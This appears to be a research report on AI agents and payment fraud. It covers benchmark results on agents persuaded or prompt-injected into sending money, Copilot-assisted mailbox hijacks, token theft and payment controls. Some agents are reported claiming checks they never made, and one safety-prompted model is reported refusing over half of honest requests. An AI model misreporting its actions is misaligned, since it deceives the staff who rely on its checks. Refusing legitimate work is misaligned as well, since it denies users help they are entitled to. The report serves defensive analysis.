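| Model | Chinese | English | Chinese, with injection added | Honest Chinese requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | Not tested | 42.5% | Not tested |
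| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 68.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 35.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 86.2% | 0% |

The safety prompt cut GPT-5.4's rate in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%, or one task in 160. With the prompt, the agent also refused more than half of the honest requests and completed only 27.5% of them. It refused 45% of honest requests even without the prompt. Much of its safety came from refusing honest and dishonest requests alike, which makes it of little use to a purchasing manager.

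The protection also depended on the attacker using persuasion alone. When the attacker added injected commands to the conversation, GPT-5.4's failure rate with the safety prompt rose to 45.0%. In English it reached 70.6%, almost the same as the 72.5% without the safety prompt. For Opus 4.6, however, injection cut failures in Chinese by more than half, probably because the crude command exposed the con. These results support the conclusion of He and colleagues that resisting persuasion and resisting injection are separate abilities.

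The agents rarely checked what the con artist told them, even though their standard instructions required them to verify suspicious requests independently. DeepSeek-v4 verified the largest share of the claims it could have checked, 31.6%, yet attacks on it in Chinese still succeeded 75.0% of the time.

Checking a request helps only if someone honest answers. In half of the tasks, the agent could reach real contacts who would deny the story. In a quarter, it could reach nobody, and the scams succeeded far more often. In the remaining quarter, the con artist's accomplices answered. In one of those conversations, DeepSeek-v4 tried all five available ways of checking, got false confirmation and sent $6,550 in six payments.

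The workplace tasks are the closest to BEC. Attacks succeeded in 31.7% of the Chinese ones and 65.0% of the English ones. The researchers attribute such gaps to language and culture, but they designed the two sets separately, so the English tasks may have been harder for the agents. Many of the other tasks imitate scams against private individuals, such as one about a relative's medical emergency. The benchmark used one attacker model and no voice or video, so it can't show how an agent would cope with an experienced fraudster.

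People spent about an hour designing each task, with advice from anti-fraud specialists. Against Qwen3-8B, the human designs succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best AI-designed set. At the $62 hourly rate that Heiding and colleagues used, designing one task costs about 2,000 times as much as a three-cent personalised email. That is still small compared with an average BEC theft, and a criminal could reuse the plan.

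OpenAI has since released successors to GPT-5.4 and GPT-6, and Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.6. GPT-6's 16.9% is the most relevant figure for current models, though He and colleagues tested GPT-6 only in Chinese.

### Checks that never happened

He and colleagues also counted how often an agent claimed to have done something, such as calling the police, when the log showed it hadn't. In the 160 standard Chinese conversations, GPT-6 made 54 such claims and Opus 4.6 made 195. The safety prompt raised the number for GLM-5 from 187 to 221, even though fewer attacks succeeded. With the same prompt, the number for GPT-5.4 fell from 64 to 52.

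The researchers argue that much of Opus 4.6's apparent safety comes from such false claims. The count does not fully support that conclusion. A false claim to a scammer may do no harm and could even gain time, and according to the log, no money moved in 65% of the tasks.

A false claim to the firm's own staff would be much more dangerous. If the agent told the clerk at Hallam & Reed that it had called Norrvik and confirmed the new account, he would probably not call again, and he would pay the thief because he believed the account had been checked. SEA offers some reassurance, since the same models seldom made false claims when handling honest requests, with a highest count of six in 40 tasks.

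In a joint test, the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes gave three agents realistic tasks for simulated users and also found mismatches between what the agents claimed and what they did (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). This suggests that the problem isn't limited to conversations with swindlers. None of the three agents was fully correct and safe in every scenario. A firm that relies on an agent's checks should therefore confirm the call in the phone system's records, which don't depend on the agent's account.

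### Knowing about fraud and acting on it

*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes SCAM, the password-manager company's test of whether agents act on what they know. It put eight models through 30 workplace scenarios. In most, the user asked for something ordinary, such as opening a shared document, and doing it carelessly led to harm, even though the scenario contained no planted instructions. Average safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores measure behaviour, including whether the agent warned its user, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give an attack success rate.

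In Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, Meller says that every frontier model can identify a phishing page when asked. Yet Opus 4.6 followed a link to a fake login page, fetched the user's real password and submitted it before telling the user that the address looked fraudulent.

A 1,200-word document of general security advice raised every model's average score to between 95% and 99%. 1Password wrote both the advice and the test and has a commercial interest in how agents handle passwords, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere. Still, the improvement is plausible for mistakes a careful reader could avoid, such as following a link without reading the web address.

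*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source web agent systems on AgentBait, a set of 500 tasks with deceptive pages, including tasks about answering email. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. Short, general safety instructions helped least of the defences tested. A separate program that compared each page and proposed action with the user's task and known facts cut the attacks' success rate by 78.1% on average.

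The program worked partly because the researchers had supplied facts that could expose the deception. In one example, the agent had a note saying that a job application required no sensitive information, which contradicted a page's request for an identity number. Agents in real use will often have no such note. AgentBait's 67.5% is a poor estimate for current products because the study used GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced long ago, and didn't test commercial web agents.

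The wording of an agent's standing instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models with ten sets of instructions on synthetic emails. GPT-4o mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first and 97% when they stressed efficiency. OpenAI has replaced this model too, but firms still have to choose between caution and speed when they set up an agent.

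Telling models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's worked well until the attacker owned both domains. Some configurations then caught only about half as many phishing emails as before. Litvak found that the models had usually followed their instructions correctly but reached the wrong answer because the attacker controlled the evidence. He recommends giving agents outside information, such as a domain's age.

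### Agents and tired employees

One argument for using agents is that software can check the sender's address on the thousandth invoice as carefully as on the first, whereas a clerk may stop reading addresses after a hundred. Another is that a firm can give every copy of an agent new instructions in an afternoon. Training employees, by contrast, did little good in the San Diego hospital study, and Litvak cites an experiment with 12,511 employees in which it had no significant effect on clicks.

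According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), a maximally intelligent model should eventually resist social engineering better than a human agent, but using one won't always be feasible or affordable. The company recommends giving an agent the same kind of limits as a customer-service worker, who may be allowed to issue refunds only up to a fixed amount because some customers will lie. OpenAI sells agents and has reason to be optimistic about them, but its advice assumes that some deceptions will succeed.

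Studies disagree about whether agents are easier to manipulate than people. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested people and agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as extras added to a shopping basket without asking. The designs worked on people in 31% of the constructed tasks and on agents in 60% to 79%. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer did worse. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded. But *SusBench* (2025) compared 29 people with five agents on similar designs and found that they did about equally well overall. Neither study compared how agents and the employees who normally handle payment requests respond to a fraudulent one.

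Agents may be riskier than human clerks because many firms will use copies of the same one. Clerks differ in what they know and how suspicious they are on a given day, so a trick that fools one may not fool another. Wu, Hong and colleagues warn that a single deceptive page could produce thousands of identical unsafe actions by agents. In 1Password's test, according to Meller, GPT-4.1 Mini failed the same scenarios in the same way every time.

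Suppose 1,000 firms each employ a clerk who has an independent 5% chance of believing a false request. One email to each firm would deceive about 50 clerks. Now suppose the firms use identical agents instead, and each false request has a 5% chance of deceiving all of them and otherwise deceives none. A criminal who sends the same request to every firm would usually deceive none of the agents but occasionally deceive all 1,000. The average is still 50, so identical weaknesses don't by themselves raise the criminal's expected return.

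Identical copies of an agent raise the criminal's success rate if the criminal can find out which requests work before using them. If each of 20 different requests has an independent 5% chance of working on every copy, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The criminal could then send that request to all 1,000 firms using the agent, and the success rate would be close to 100% instead of 5%. Testing requests on one human clerk would reveal much less about the other 999. AgentPhishing's adapted emails show that feedback from an agent can make attacks on it much more successful, at least for some models.

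Firms using the same model may give their agents different instructions and permissions, and Litvak's results show how much difference instructions can make. Models also vary. In AgentPhishing, no set of adapted emails worked well against all six of the original agents, and Sonnet 5 resisted every set. The danger is greatest if many firms choose the same cheap model and keep its default settings.

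A shared weakness is also easier to fix, because a developer that learns of it can correct every copy at once. How much a criminal earns before the fix depends on how soon someone notices the weakness.

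## Agents used to impersonate the people they work for

A criminal who has taken over a user's account can give the agent orders directly, without the deception that planted commands and false requests depend on. The agent treats whoever controls the account as its user, because it has little evidence of identity beyond the password or login session that the mail service checks.

In Wu and colleagues' notation, a stranger can only add to M, the mail the agent retrieves, and hope that the model acts on it, while an intruder writes I, the user's request. Many defences against deceiving an agent therefore don't stop an intruder. The most successful one in the mailbox experiment checked whether an action suited the user's task, but an intruder sets that task. David C's rule is that an agent's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. This also fails, because the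 intruder's text appears to come from the account's owner.

A criminal can impersonate someone by hijacking their account, stealing the access token of an application connected to the account, or deceiving their agent into writing to other people in their name.

| Route | What the criminal has | What limits the criminal | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked account | The owner's password or login session | The owner's own permissions | Locking the intruder out |
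| Stolen token | A key issued to a connected application | The application's permissions | Revoking the token |
| Deceived agent | An address to write to | The agent's permissions, and what the deception can make it do | Changing the agent or its permissions |

Only a hijacked account reliably lets a criminal both write as the owner and read the replies. This matters in payment diversion, because a clerk may reply with a question that the criminal has to answer. An application's token may allow reading but not sending. A criminal who deceives an agent usually can't see the replies unless the agent passes them on.

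### A simulated theft with Microsoft Copilot

In August 2026, Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* described an attack its own testers carried out with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software. They started with control of an employee's mailbox and ended with a finance team redirecting a simulated $247,500 payment, about twice the mean BEC loss reported to the FBI. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Email AI Assistants Could Help Attackers Hijack Accounts* reported that the attack took place in Barracuda's laboratory.

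Copilot sped up the testers' reading and writing. It summarised the company's structure, current conversations and pending payments, and it drafted messages in the style of the people whose mailboxes the testers controlled. It also helped them conceal the intrusion. An intruder could have done all of this by hand, but reading months of someone else's correspondence is slow. Barracuda reports that Copilot summarised the financial mail in seconds.

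The assistant did not break into the first mailbox, which SecurityWeek calls the most difficult part. The testers captured the chief executive's login session with an ordinary phishing link, although Copilot had drafted the rest of the message. The finance team still had to believe the request and change the bank details, and a real thief would have needed an account to receive the money.

The demonstration is good evidence that an assistant can do this work, but it doesn't measure how much time the assistant saves, because Barracuda gives no total time for the attack and didn't repeat it without Copilot. Barracuda also writes that the danger applies equally to other widely available assistants, which is plausible, but it used only Copilot.

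The demonstration also doesn't give a success rate. Everyone in the simulation did what the testers needed; SecurityWeek says "all the chips fell nicely". A real chief executive might have ignored the link, and a real finance team might have phoned to check. SecurityWeek adds that the researchers wanted to show what attackers could do, not what they were likely to do. Neither account cites a criminal who has used a mailbox assistant this way, but such cases could go unnoticed because a firm that lost money to a hijacked mailbox might never check what the intruder had asked the assistant.

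### The same idea in 2024

Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect who co-founded the security firm Zenity, had demonstrated much the same thing two years earlier at Black Hat, a security conference. He used Copilot to search a user's mail, imitate their writing style and send messages to their contacts. This worked only if an attacker had already got into the account, as Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) points out.

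Bargury said that a hacker would spend days writing the right email, while Copilot could produce hundreds in a few minutes. His estimate probably exaggerates the assistant's contribution today, because an ordinary chatbot can also write hundreds of personalised emails for a few cents each. The assistant's advantage is that it can draw on the owner's correspondence, which shows what project a colleague is working on and how the owner usually signs off.

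Microsoft's Phillip Misner replied that the risks resembled those of other techniques intruders use once inside an account, and that monitoring could help stop them. Barracuda reached almost the same conclusion in 2026.

Microsoft has had time to fix the particular weaknesses that Bargury found. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that he had already counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot. But these mechanisms scan the assistant's inputs and outputs, and a request to summarise recent invoices looks harmless whoever sends it, since a purchasing manager may ask for the same thing. Blocking such requests would make the assistant useless to its owner, which probably explains why the basic idea still worked in Barracuda's laboratory two years later.

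### Tokens stolen from an AI chat agent's maker

An agent needs credentials for the services it connects to, so the company that makes it can hold credentials for many customers' accounts. In August 2025, a thief exploited this at Salesloft, a sales software company whose products include Drift, which The Hacker News (2025) describes as an AI chat agent.

Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores firms' sales records. The theft began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

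On 9 August, the thief also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens opened only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, and no others at the same firms.

The investigators believe that the thief mainly wanted more credentials and searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other services. They mention no diverted payment and no message sent in an employee's name, so this was not an ordinary BEC case. The thief posed as an application, rather than a person, to the services involved.

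Drift's AI had no known part in the theft either. The investigators don't mention anyone deceiving the chat agent or giving it orders, and a calendar program with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the thief. But each agent a firm connects to its accounts adds another company whose security the firm depends on. A single theft of tokens let the criminal reach hundreds of targets, which spreads the fixed cost (F) over far more targets than hijacking one mailbox at a time.

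Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google confirmed the email access on 28 August, 19 days after the thief had read the mail, and revoked the tokens used for it too. Revoking a token stops further reading but can't retrieve what someone has already copied, and a criminal could still use a list of unpaid invoices to divert payments.

### Binance's hijacked AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Most of what is publicly known about their methods comes from the company's own report of 3 November. In it, Binance said the attack "was not a single isolated breach or a simple phishing incident" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*).

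The attackers prepared for about five months. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download malicious software as an interview assignment. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to compromise two colleagues' machines. Credentials stolen from one of those machines helped them empty the wallets nine days later.

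*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that freezes and interceptions had stopped about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen funds, by 3 November. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies responsibility.

The published accounts don't make clear what Binance used the AI tool for, which systems it could reach, or whether it carried out the attackers' instructions as a mailbox agent would. The attackers may have given it orders from the engineer's account or exploited an ordinary software flaw in it. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool could reach more than it should have, or that the wrong people could use it.

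Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the hack on vibe coding, the practice of having AI write software from plain-language requests. His article supports a link, because the engineer who downloaded the tampered tool in June wanted to install an AI coding program. But Binance replaced that computer, and the attackers got back in through the job interview, so the headline makes one early mistake sound like the whole cause. Landymore also wonders whether AI generated the fake recruiter's photos and videos, but acknowledges that the report doesn't establish this.

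In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, said the only new element of the attack was the victim's internal AI tool, not any AI the attacker had. He described the rest as classic methods that didn't require a model.

Binance, however, described the fake recruiter as more advanced and deceptive than earlier attempts. Having just lost $6.3 billion, Binance has reason to describe its attackers as exceptional, so Segal may still be right about the methods. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. This is compatible with Segal's view, because the attackers may have used AI for work they could have done without it.

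The Binance theft wasn't an ordinary BEC case either. The attackers used social engineering to get an engineer to run software and then moved the money themselves, whereas in ordinary BEC they would have deceived a clerk into making a payment. Counting the theft as BEC would roughly triple the losses that the FBI recorded for 2025. It is relevant to email fraud more narrowly, as a rare public example of criminals using a company's own AI tool, from an employee's computer, to get further into the company.

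### A deceived agent that writes to others

In the mailbox trials, the agents that Wu and colleagues deceived often sent phishing mail from their users' accounts. Changing the user's password wouldn't stop this, because the attack doesn't rely on a stolen password.

In 2024, Bargury also told Schwartz that he could enter a user's conversation with Copilot "from the outside" and control everything the assistant did on the user's behalf.

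In another of his demonstrations, the agent misleads its own user rather than impersonating them. *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Copilot could present a criminal's bank details as a trusted company's because it had found them in an email. An employee who relied on the answer would send the payment to the criminal. The employee can still check the account number against the one on file. When an agent writes to somebody else as its user, the user may not know about the message, and the recipient believes that a colleague wrote it.

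Deceiving an agent is less useful to a criminal than hijacking the account, because a criminal without access to the mailbox has to guess whom the user writes to and which payments are due. In the October invoice fraud, the criminals had to invent an earlier conversation.

### Speed and privileges

Barracuda concludes that the main risk from AI assistants is that they let attackers exploit a hijacked account's privileges with much greater speed, scale and effectiveness, not that they create new privileges. If this is true, a firm that already limits what each account can do doesn't need a separate set of limits for its assistant.

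If an assistant can do only what the user's account is already allowed to do, an intruder who controls the account gains no new powers from the assistant, but can use the existing ones faster. This seems to have been true in Barracuda's test, since Copilot had essentially the same access as the chief executive.

An AI assistant should have no privileges beyond its user's, but some have had them by mistake. Lazzaro reports that Bargury used careful wording to get Copilot to reveal information that the user had no permission to see, and that Richard Harang, a security architect at Nvidia, had also found language models mishandling document permissions. These mistakes date from 2024, and Microsoft was working with Bargury on the flaws he found, so they are not evidence about today's Copilot. They do show that a firm has to test whether its own assistant stays within its user's permissions.

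Binance may be another exception. If the engineer could not have reached his colleagues' computers without the AI tool, the tool had privileges he lacked; otherwise, it only made reaching them easier. The public record doesn't show which is true, but firms often build internal tools to work across several systems, and such a tool is more likely to exceed one employee's permissions than an assistant confined to that employee's mailbox.

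Speed and privileges are also hard to separate in practice. Barracuda's testers started with an ordinary employee's account and finished with the chief executive's. The assistant had no special access to the second account, but it helped write the message that got the testers into it. A patient and skilled intruder could have written that message without help. But many intruders lack the patience or the skill, and the assistant could help them gain the chief executive's privileges when they would otherwise have failed.

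Barracuda's claim therefore holds for a well-built mailbox assistant, as long as "privileges" means formal permissions. A firm that uses the claim to judge its risk should also consider how much material its employees are allowed to read but never would read.

### Reading time as a protection

A large mailbox used to offer some protection because it took so long to read. The intruders at Norfund watched an employee's mail for months, which gave Norfund months to discover them. If an AI assistant can find the pending payments in seconds, defenders may lose most of that time.

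Finishing quickly helps an intruder more if the risk of discovery is spread over time than if most of it comes at login. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an intruder has a 2% chance of discovery each day. The total chance over two weeks is about 25%, and finishing in one day would cut it to 2%. If the intruder instead has a 20% chance of discovery at login and a 0.4% chance on each day after that, the total over two weeks is about 24%, but finishing in one day would cut it only to 20%.

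Barracuda's account supports the second pattern. It describes the intruder's position as fragile at the beginning, when a single login notification could reveal the break-in. An assistant can't remove that risk, because the notification may arrive before the intruder has used the assistant. There are no published figures for discovery rates by day, so it is unknown how much an assistant reduces the chance of discovery.

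The intruder may also have to wait for a payment to fall due, as happened at Norfund. Using the agent therefore saves the most time when a suitable payment is already pending, as in Barracuda's simulation.

The usual reply to the objection is that a fast intruder still leaves signs. Barracuda lists unusual account behaviour and suspicious changes to mailbox rules among the signs defenders can detect. An assistant can add to the evidence because, according to SecurityWeek, its logs would normally show what the intruder asked. Investigators could learn from those questions what the intruder was looking for, which they can't learn from the record of an ordinary login. In the Drift case, the thief deleted some traces, but Larsen and colleagues found that the logs survived.

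Some of these signs are less dependable than they sound. A question to an assistant doesn't resemble the bulk downloads and odd searches that monitoring software often looks for. Bargury, Sharbat and colleagues (2024) said in *Living off Microsoft Copilot* that they could take data out through the assistant without creating any logs. Bargury told Schwartz that Microsoft's behaviour monitoring might notice a burst of conversations with Copilot but would miss a single precise attack. SecurityWeek's more recent statement suggests that logging has improved, though SecurityWeek also notes that Barracuda's testers tried to erase the evidence of their own use.

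Barracuda says that the final message to the finance team contained nothing for traditional email security to flag, but that its own customers would have been safe. These claims can both be true, because a service that monitors accounts can detect activity that a message filter may miss. But Barracuda sells the monitoring service and doesn't describe testing it against this attack.

ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* (2026), a summary from Thailand's cyber response team, passes on advice to give AI accounts only the access they need and to monitor user behaviour continuously. Limiting access is more dependable than monitoring because it works even if nobody notices the intruder. If an assistant can't search the finance folders, a thief can't use it to summarise them, though neither can its owner.

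Warning signs help only if someone acts on them in time. Norfund received three warnings about its hijacked mailbox and still lost the money. An intruder who uses an assistant may need less time, so a security team that takes two days to investigate an alert could stop a two-week intrusion but be too late to stop one that lasts an afternoon.

The people who notice first may also have a reason to keep quiet. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that an employee deceived by a fake job interview has to admit to job hunting in order to report it. He had no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends that firms promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward, which costs almost nothing and could lead people to report days earlier.

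## Which checks stop a fraudulent payment, and who bears the loss

An early report can help a bank freeze stolen money, but it is better to catch the false request before anyone pays. The most reliable way to do that is an independent check, one whose answer the sender of the message cannot influence. A call to the number on file is independent because it reaches Norrvik's real bookkeeper whatever the thief wrote, whereas the thief would answer a question sent by email.

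By this standard, the usual controls differ a lot.

| Control | Source of the answer | Independent of the sender? | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back check | The real supplier | Yes | Ratings by finance staff, individual cases |
| Approval by two people | A colleague, who may be reading the same message | Only if the colleague checks elsewhere | Ratings and cases, including failures |
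| Matching the account name to its number | The bank that holds the account | Mostly, but a criminal may open an account in the right name | Counts of mismatches |
| Payment delay | None | It only gives time for a check | Mostly advice |
| Payment limit | None | Yes, but it caps the loss without detecting fraud | Mostly advice |
| Mail filtering | The message itself | No | Counts of blocked messages |
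| Approval of an agent's action | Whatever the approver sees | Only if the agent didn't write it | Advice |

### Call-backs and second approvers

The American Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 finance staff in January. About 94% said their organisation confirms transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from its own records. Of these, 63% rated the practice very effective, the highest share for any of eight measures against BEC, compared with 42% for training employees to spot fraudulent emails. These ratings are opinions, and a firm that has never noticed a fraud may overrate its controls.

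AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) suggests why so many firms still lose money even if nearly all of them use callbacks. In several incidents, staff skipped the call or asked for confirmation by email, sometimes in the same thread as the request. One organisation made three payments totalling $150,000 to a supposed vendor and recovered $915.

Another respondent's accounts department did call, but used the number in the fraudulent email. The company kept its money through two accidents. Its system didn't record the new bank details properly, so the first payment went to the real client. When the fraudster complained, the company sent a wire, which bounced because the fraudulent account couldn't accept wires.

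AFP also writes that 20 of every 100 attempts by a fraudster succeed. This can't be the success rate per email, because the ServiceNow campaign of August 2026 would then have produced about 200,000 payments. AFP's published highlights don't show how it counted attempts, so the figure can't be used to estimate p.

A second approver adds less protection when both approvers rely on the same email. If each would believe one false invoice in ten and they judged independently, one in a hundred would get past both. But if both read the same convincing email, the second will tend to believe it whenever the first did, so the rate stays close to one in ten. One of AFP's respondents described a scammer who took over a vendor's mailbox and sent invoices that went through "with all approval steps".

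Requiring two approvals is more useful against a dishonest employee or a thief with one stolen login, unless that login lets them change the rule. ABA Banking Journal's *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit* (2026) describes how, in May 2025, a person posing as a bank fraud officer obtained Hegira Health's login details and administrative access. Someone then switched its wire transfers from two approvals to one, and the bank sent 14 wires totalling about $2.09 million. For the same reason, an agent should not have administrative access to a payment system.

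### Account names, delays and filters

Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name a payer enters with the account holder's name. Britain has a similar service called Confirmation of Payee. This check would probably have flagged the false Norrvik invoice, since a mule account is seldom in the supplier's name. It would have been much less likely to catch Rimasauskas or the Norfund thieves, whose accounts had the right names.

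Most warnings will be false alarms. Cazenave and Hollette, who work at the French bank Natixis, report in *Verification of Payee* that in December and January 66% of checks produced a match, 13% a near match and 19% no match. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, a thousand payments would produce about 190 mismatches, at most one of them fraudulent. Some mismatches occur because companies often use a trading name that differs from their legal name. Cazenave and Hollette suggest matching VAT numbers instead of names.

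They also report that most of their corporate clients, who often submit payments in bulk files, are still assessing the service, so the check is least established among the firms that pay the most invoices.

The effect of name matching on fraud is hard to measure. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports 57.4 million checks in five months. Half of the Latvians who had noticed such checks said the checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers, but those include honest mistakes as well as fraud. In Britain, the largest banks introduced name matching from 2020, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). UK Finance recorded 1,818 invoice scams against business accounts in 2020 and 1,217 in 2025, and losses fell from £43.6 million to £28.0 million. The decline is consistent with name matching being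 useful, but banks changed many other things over those years.

AFP advises firms to set standard turnaround times for payments and to look closely at anything urgent. A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the payment. Norrvik took three weeks to notice the missing money, so a 24-hour hold with no phone call would only have delayed the loss by a day. The Arup employee made 15 transfers, so a limit on the week's total would have helped more than a limit on each payment.

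Since June 2026, Nacha, which writes the rules for the American ACH payment network, has required all participants to monitor for fraud, including BEC. It is too early to know what effect the requirement has.

Mail filters aren't an independent check because they analyze material the sender supplied. They reduce the number of fraudulent requests that reach a clerk, but a firm shouldn't treat a message that got through as verified.

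### One assistant with three sets of permissions

Limiting an agent's permissions caps the loss even when detection fails, and it was among the more effective defences in the mailbox experiment by Wu and colleagues.

Suppose the purchasing manager's AI assistant at Hallam & Reed accepts one in five false notices of new bank details as genuine, whatever its permissions. The invoice at risk is for €48,000, and all the rates are made up.

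| The assistant may | What else has to go wrong | Chance of payment | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | The manager passes on its false report (1 in 10) and the clerk skips the call-back (1 in 4) | 1 in 200 | €240 |
| Read and send | The clerk trusts a message in the manager's name and skips the call-back (1 in 4) | 1 in 20 | €2,400 |
| Read, send and change supplier details | Nothing | 1 in 5 | €9,600 |

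The largest possible loss also grows. An assistant that can change a supplier's details can misdirect every payment to that supplier until somebody notices. If it can change all suppliers' details, a whole month's payments are at risk. Limiting it to changing one supplier's record a week would reduce the potential damage, though the assistant would be just as easy to fool.

Each restriction also adds work. If Hallam & Reed has 200 suppliers and one in twenty changes banks each year, a clerk has to enter ten changes a year. At 15 minutes each, including the phone call, that takes two and a half hours. Withholding this permission is well worth that time, because it cuts the expected loss per attempt by three quarters.

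Taking away the assistant's permission to send is more disruptive. If the manager has to approve 30 drafts a day at 20 seconds each, that takes her ten minutes a day, or nearly 40 hours a year, and nothing goes out while she is in a meeting. But the expected loss falls by another nine-tenths. The firm could instead let the assistant send routine messages but not forward invoices or payment requests. Taking away the permission to read would remove the remaining risk, but it would also make a mailbox assistant useless.

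*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, similarly recommends specifying the type, amount and timing of the payments an agent may make, and adding approval steps for unusual ones. It doesn't offer evidence on how much fraud these measures prevent.

### What the approver sees

Mascellino reports that Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to vendor details. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often people catch a fraudulent payment that an agent proposes, so the case for approval depends on what the approver can know.

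Suppose the assistant asks the manager to approve Norrvik's invoice, with a summary giving the amount, the due date and an assurance that the bank details are in order. She would see the same summary whether the mill or a thief had sent the invoice, so her approval would not catch the assistant's mistake. The clerk may still take her approval as evidence that somebody checked.

Now suppose ordinary software compares the invoice with the supplier's record. It shows her the old account, the new account and the phone number on file before the change arrived, and blocks the payment until she or the clerk has called that number. The assistant still finds and prepares the invoice, but the call provides information that the thief doesn't control. Whoever calls should record the result, because the agents He and colleagues tested often claimed to have made checks they hadn't made.

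In some of AFP's cases, people confirmed a request through another channel before paying. One company received an urgent payment request over WhatsApp after a deepfake video call impersonating its finance chief. Its "stop, think and ask" policy required another check, and the fraud failed. In another case, a call appeared to come from the real number of the company's bank, but an independent check with the bank exposed the caller.

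Approval also works better when it is rare. If the manager has to approve every message, she will see hundreds of harmless requests for each change of bank details and will probably start approving them without reading. Frontier Economics found that some British payment firms have moved away from simple thresholds based on amount and now target their interventions by type of scam and risk to the customer. In the riskiest cases, specialist staff speak to the customer.

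People who can approve payments don't always do so carefully. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 750 American finance workers by Yooz, which sells software for accounts departments. About 49% had approved, or almost approved, an unusual request without extra checks because it seemed to come from a trusted source.

Of the fraud attempts that respondents knew about, 22% led to a loss at teams that mixed manual and automated work. The share was 30% at highly automated teams and 42% at those that did most of the work by hand. The mixed teams' result is encouraging for systems in which software prepares payments and people confirm the risky ones. But the teams may differ in size and in the kinds of fraud they face, and nobody knows how many attempts they missed.

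### American law on agreed procedures

In an ordinary payment diversion, the customer's clerk gives the bank a genuine instruction. The bank has done what its customer asked, so the customer usually bears the loss.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every American state has adopted in much the same form, governs business transfers. New York's version appears in New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025). A payment order counts as the customer's if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under the law of agency, which governs when one party's acts bind another. Even an unauthorised order binds the customer if the customer and the bank had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

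According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, the customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order was caused neither by someone it had entrusted with payments nor by someone who got access or security information from a source it controlled. The customer's lack of fault makes no difference. A firm whose own employee connected the agent to the payment system would probably struggle to prove this.

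Goodwin considers it largely settled whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. A customer who lets another person or an AI use its credentials generally bears it, unless the customer had told the bank that the permission had ended or the bank broke its own security procedure. If Hallam & Reed were an American firm and its agent paid the false invoice, the firm would be unlikely to recover the money from its bank.

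A security procedure can include call-backs, according to the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025). Under the wording in force since 3 June 2026, requiring payment orders to come from a known email address, IP address or phone number is not by itself a security procedure. This is sensible because a criminal with a hijacked mailbox, or an agent deceived into sending a message, would meet an email requirement.

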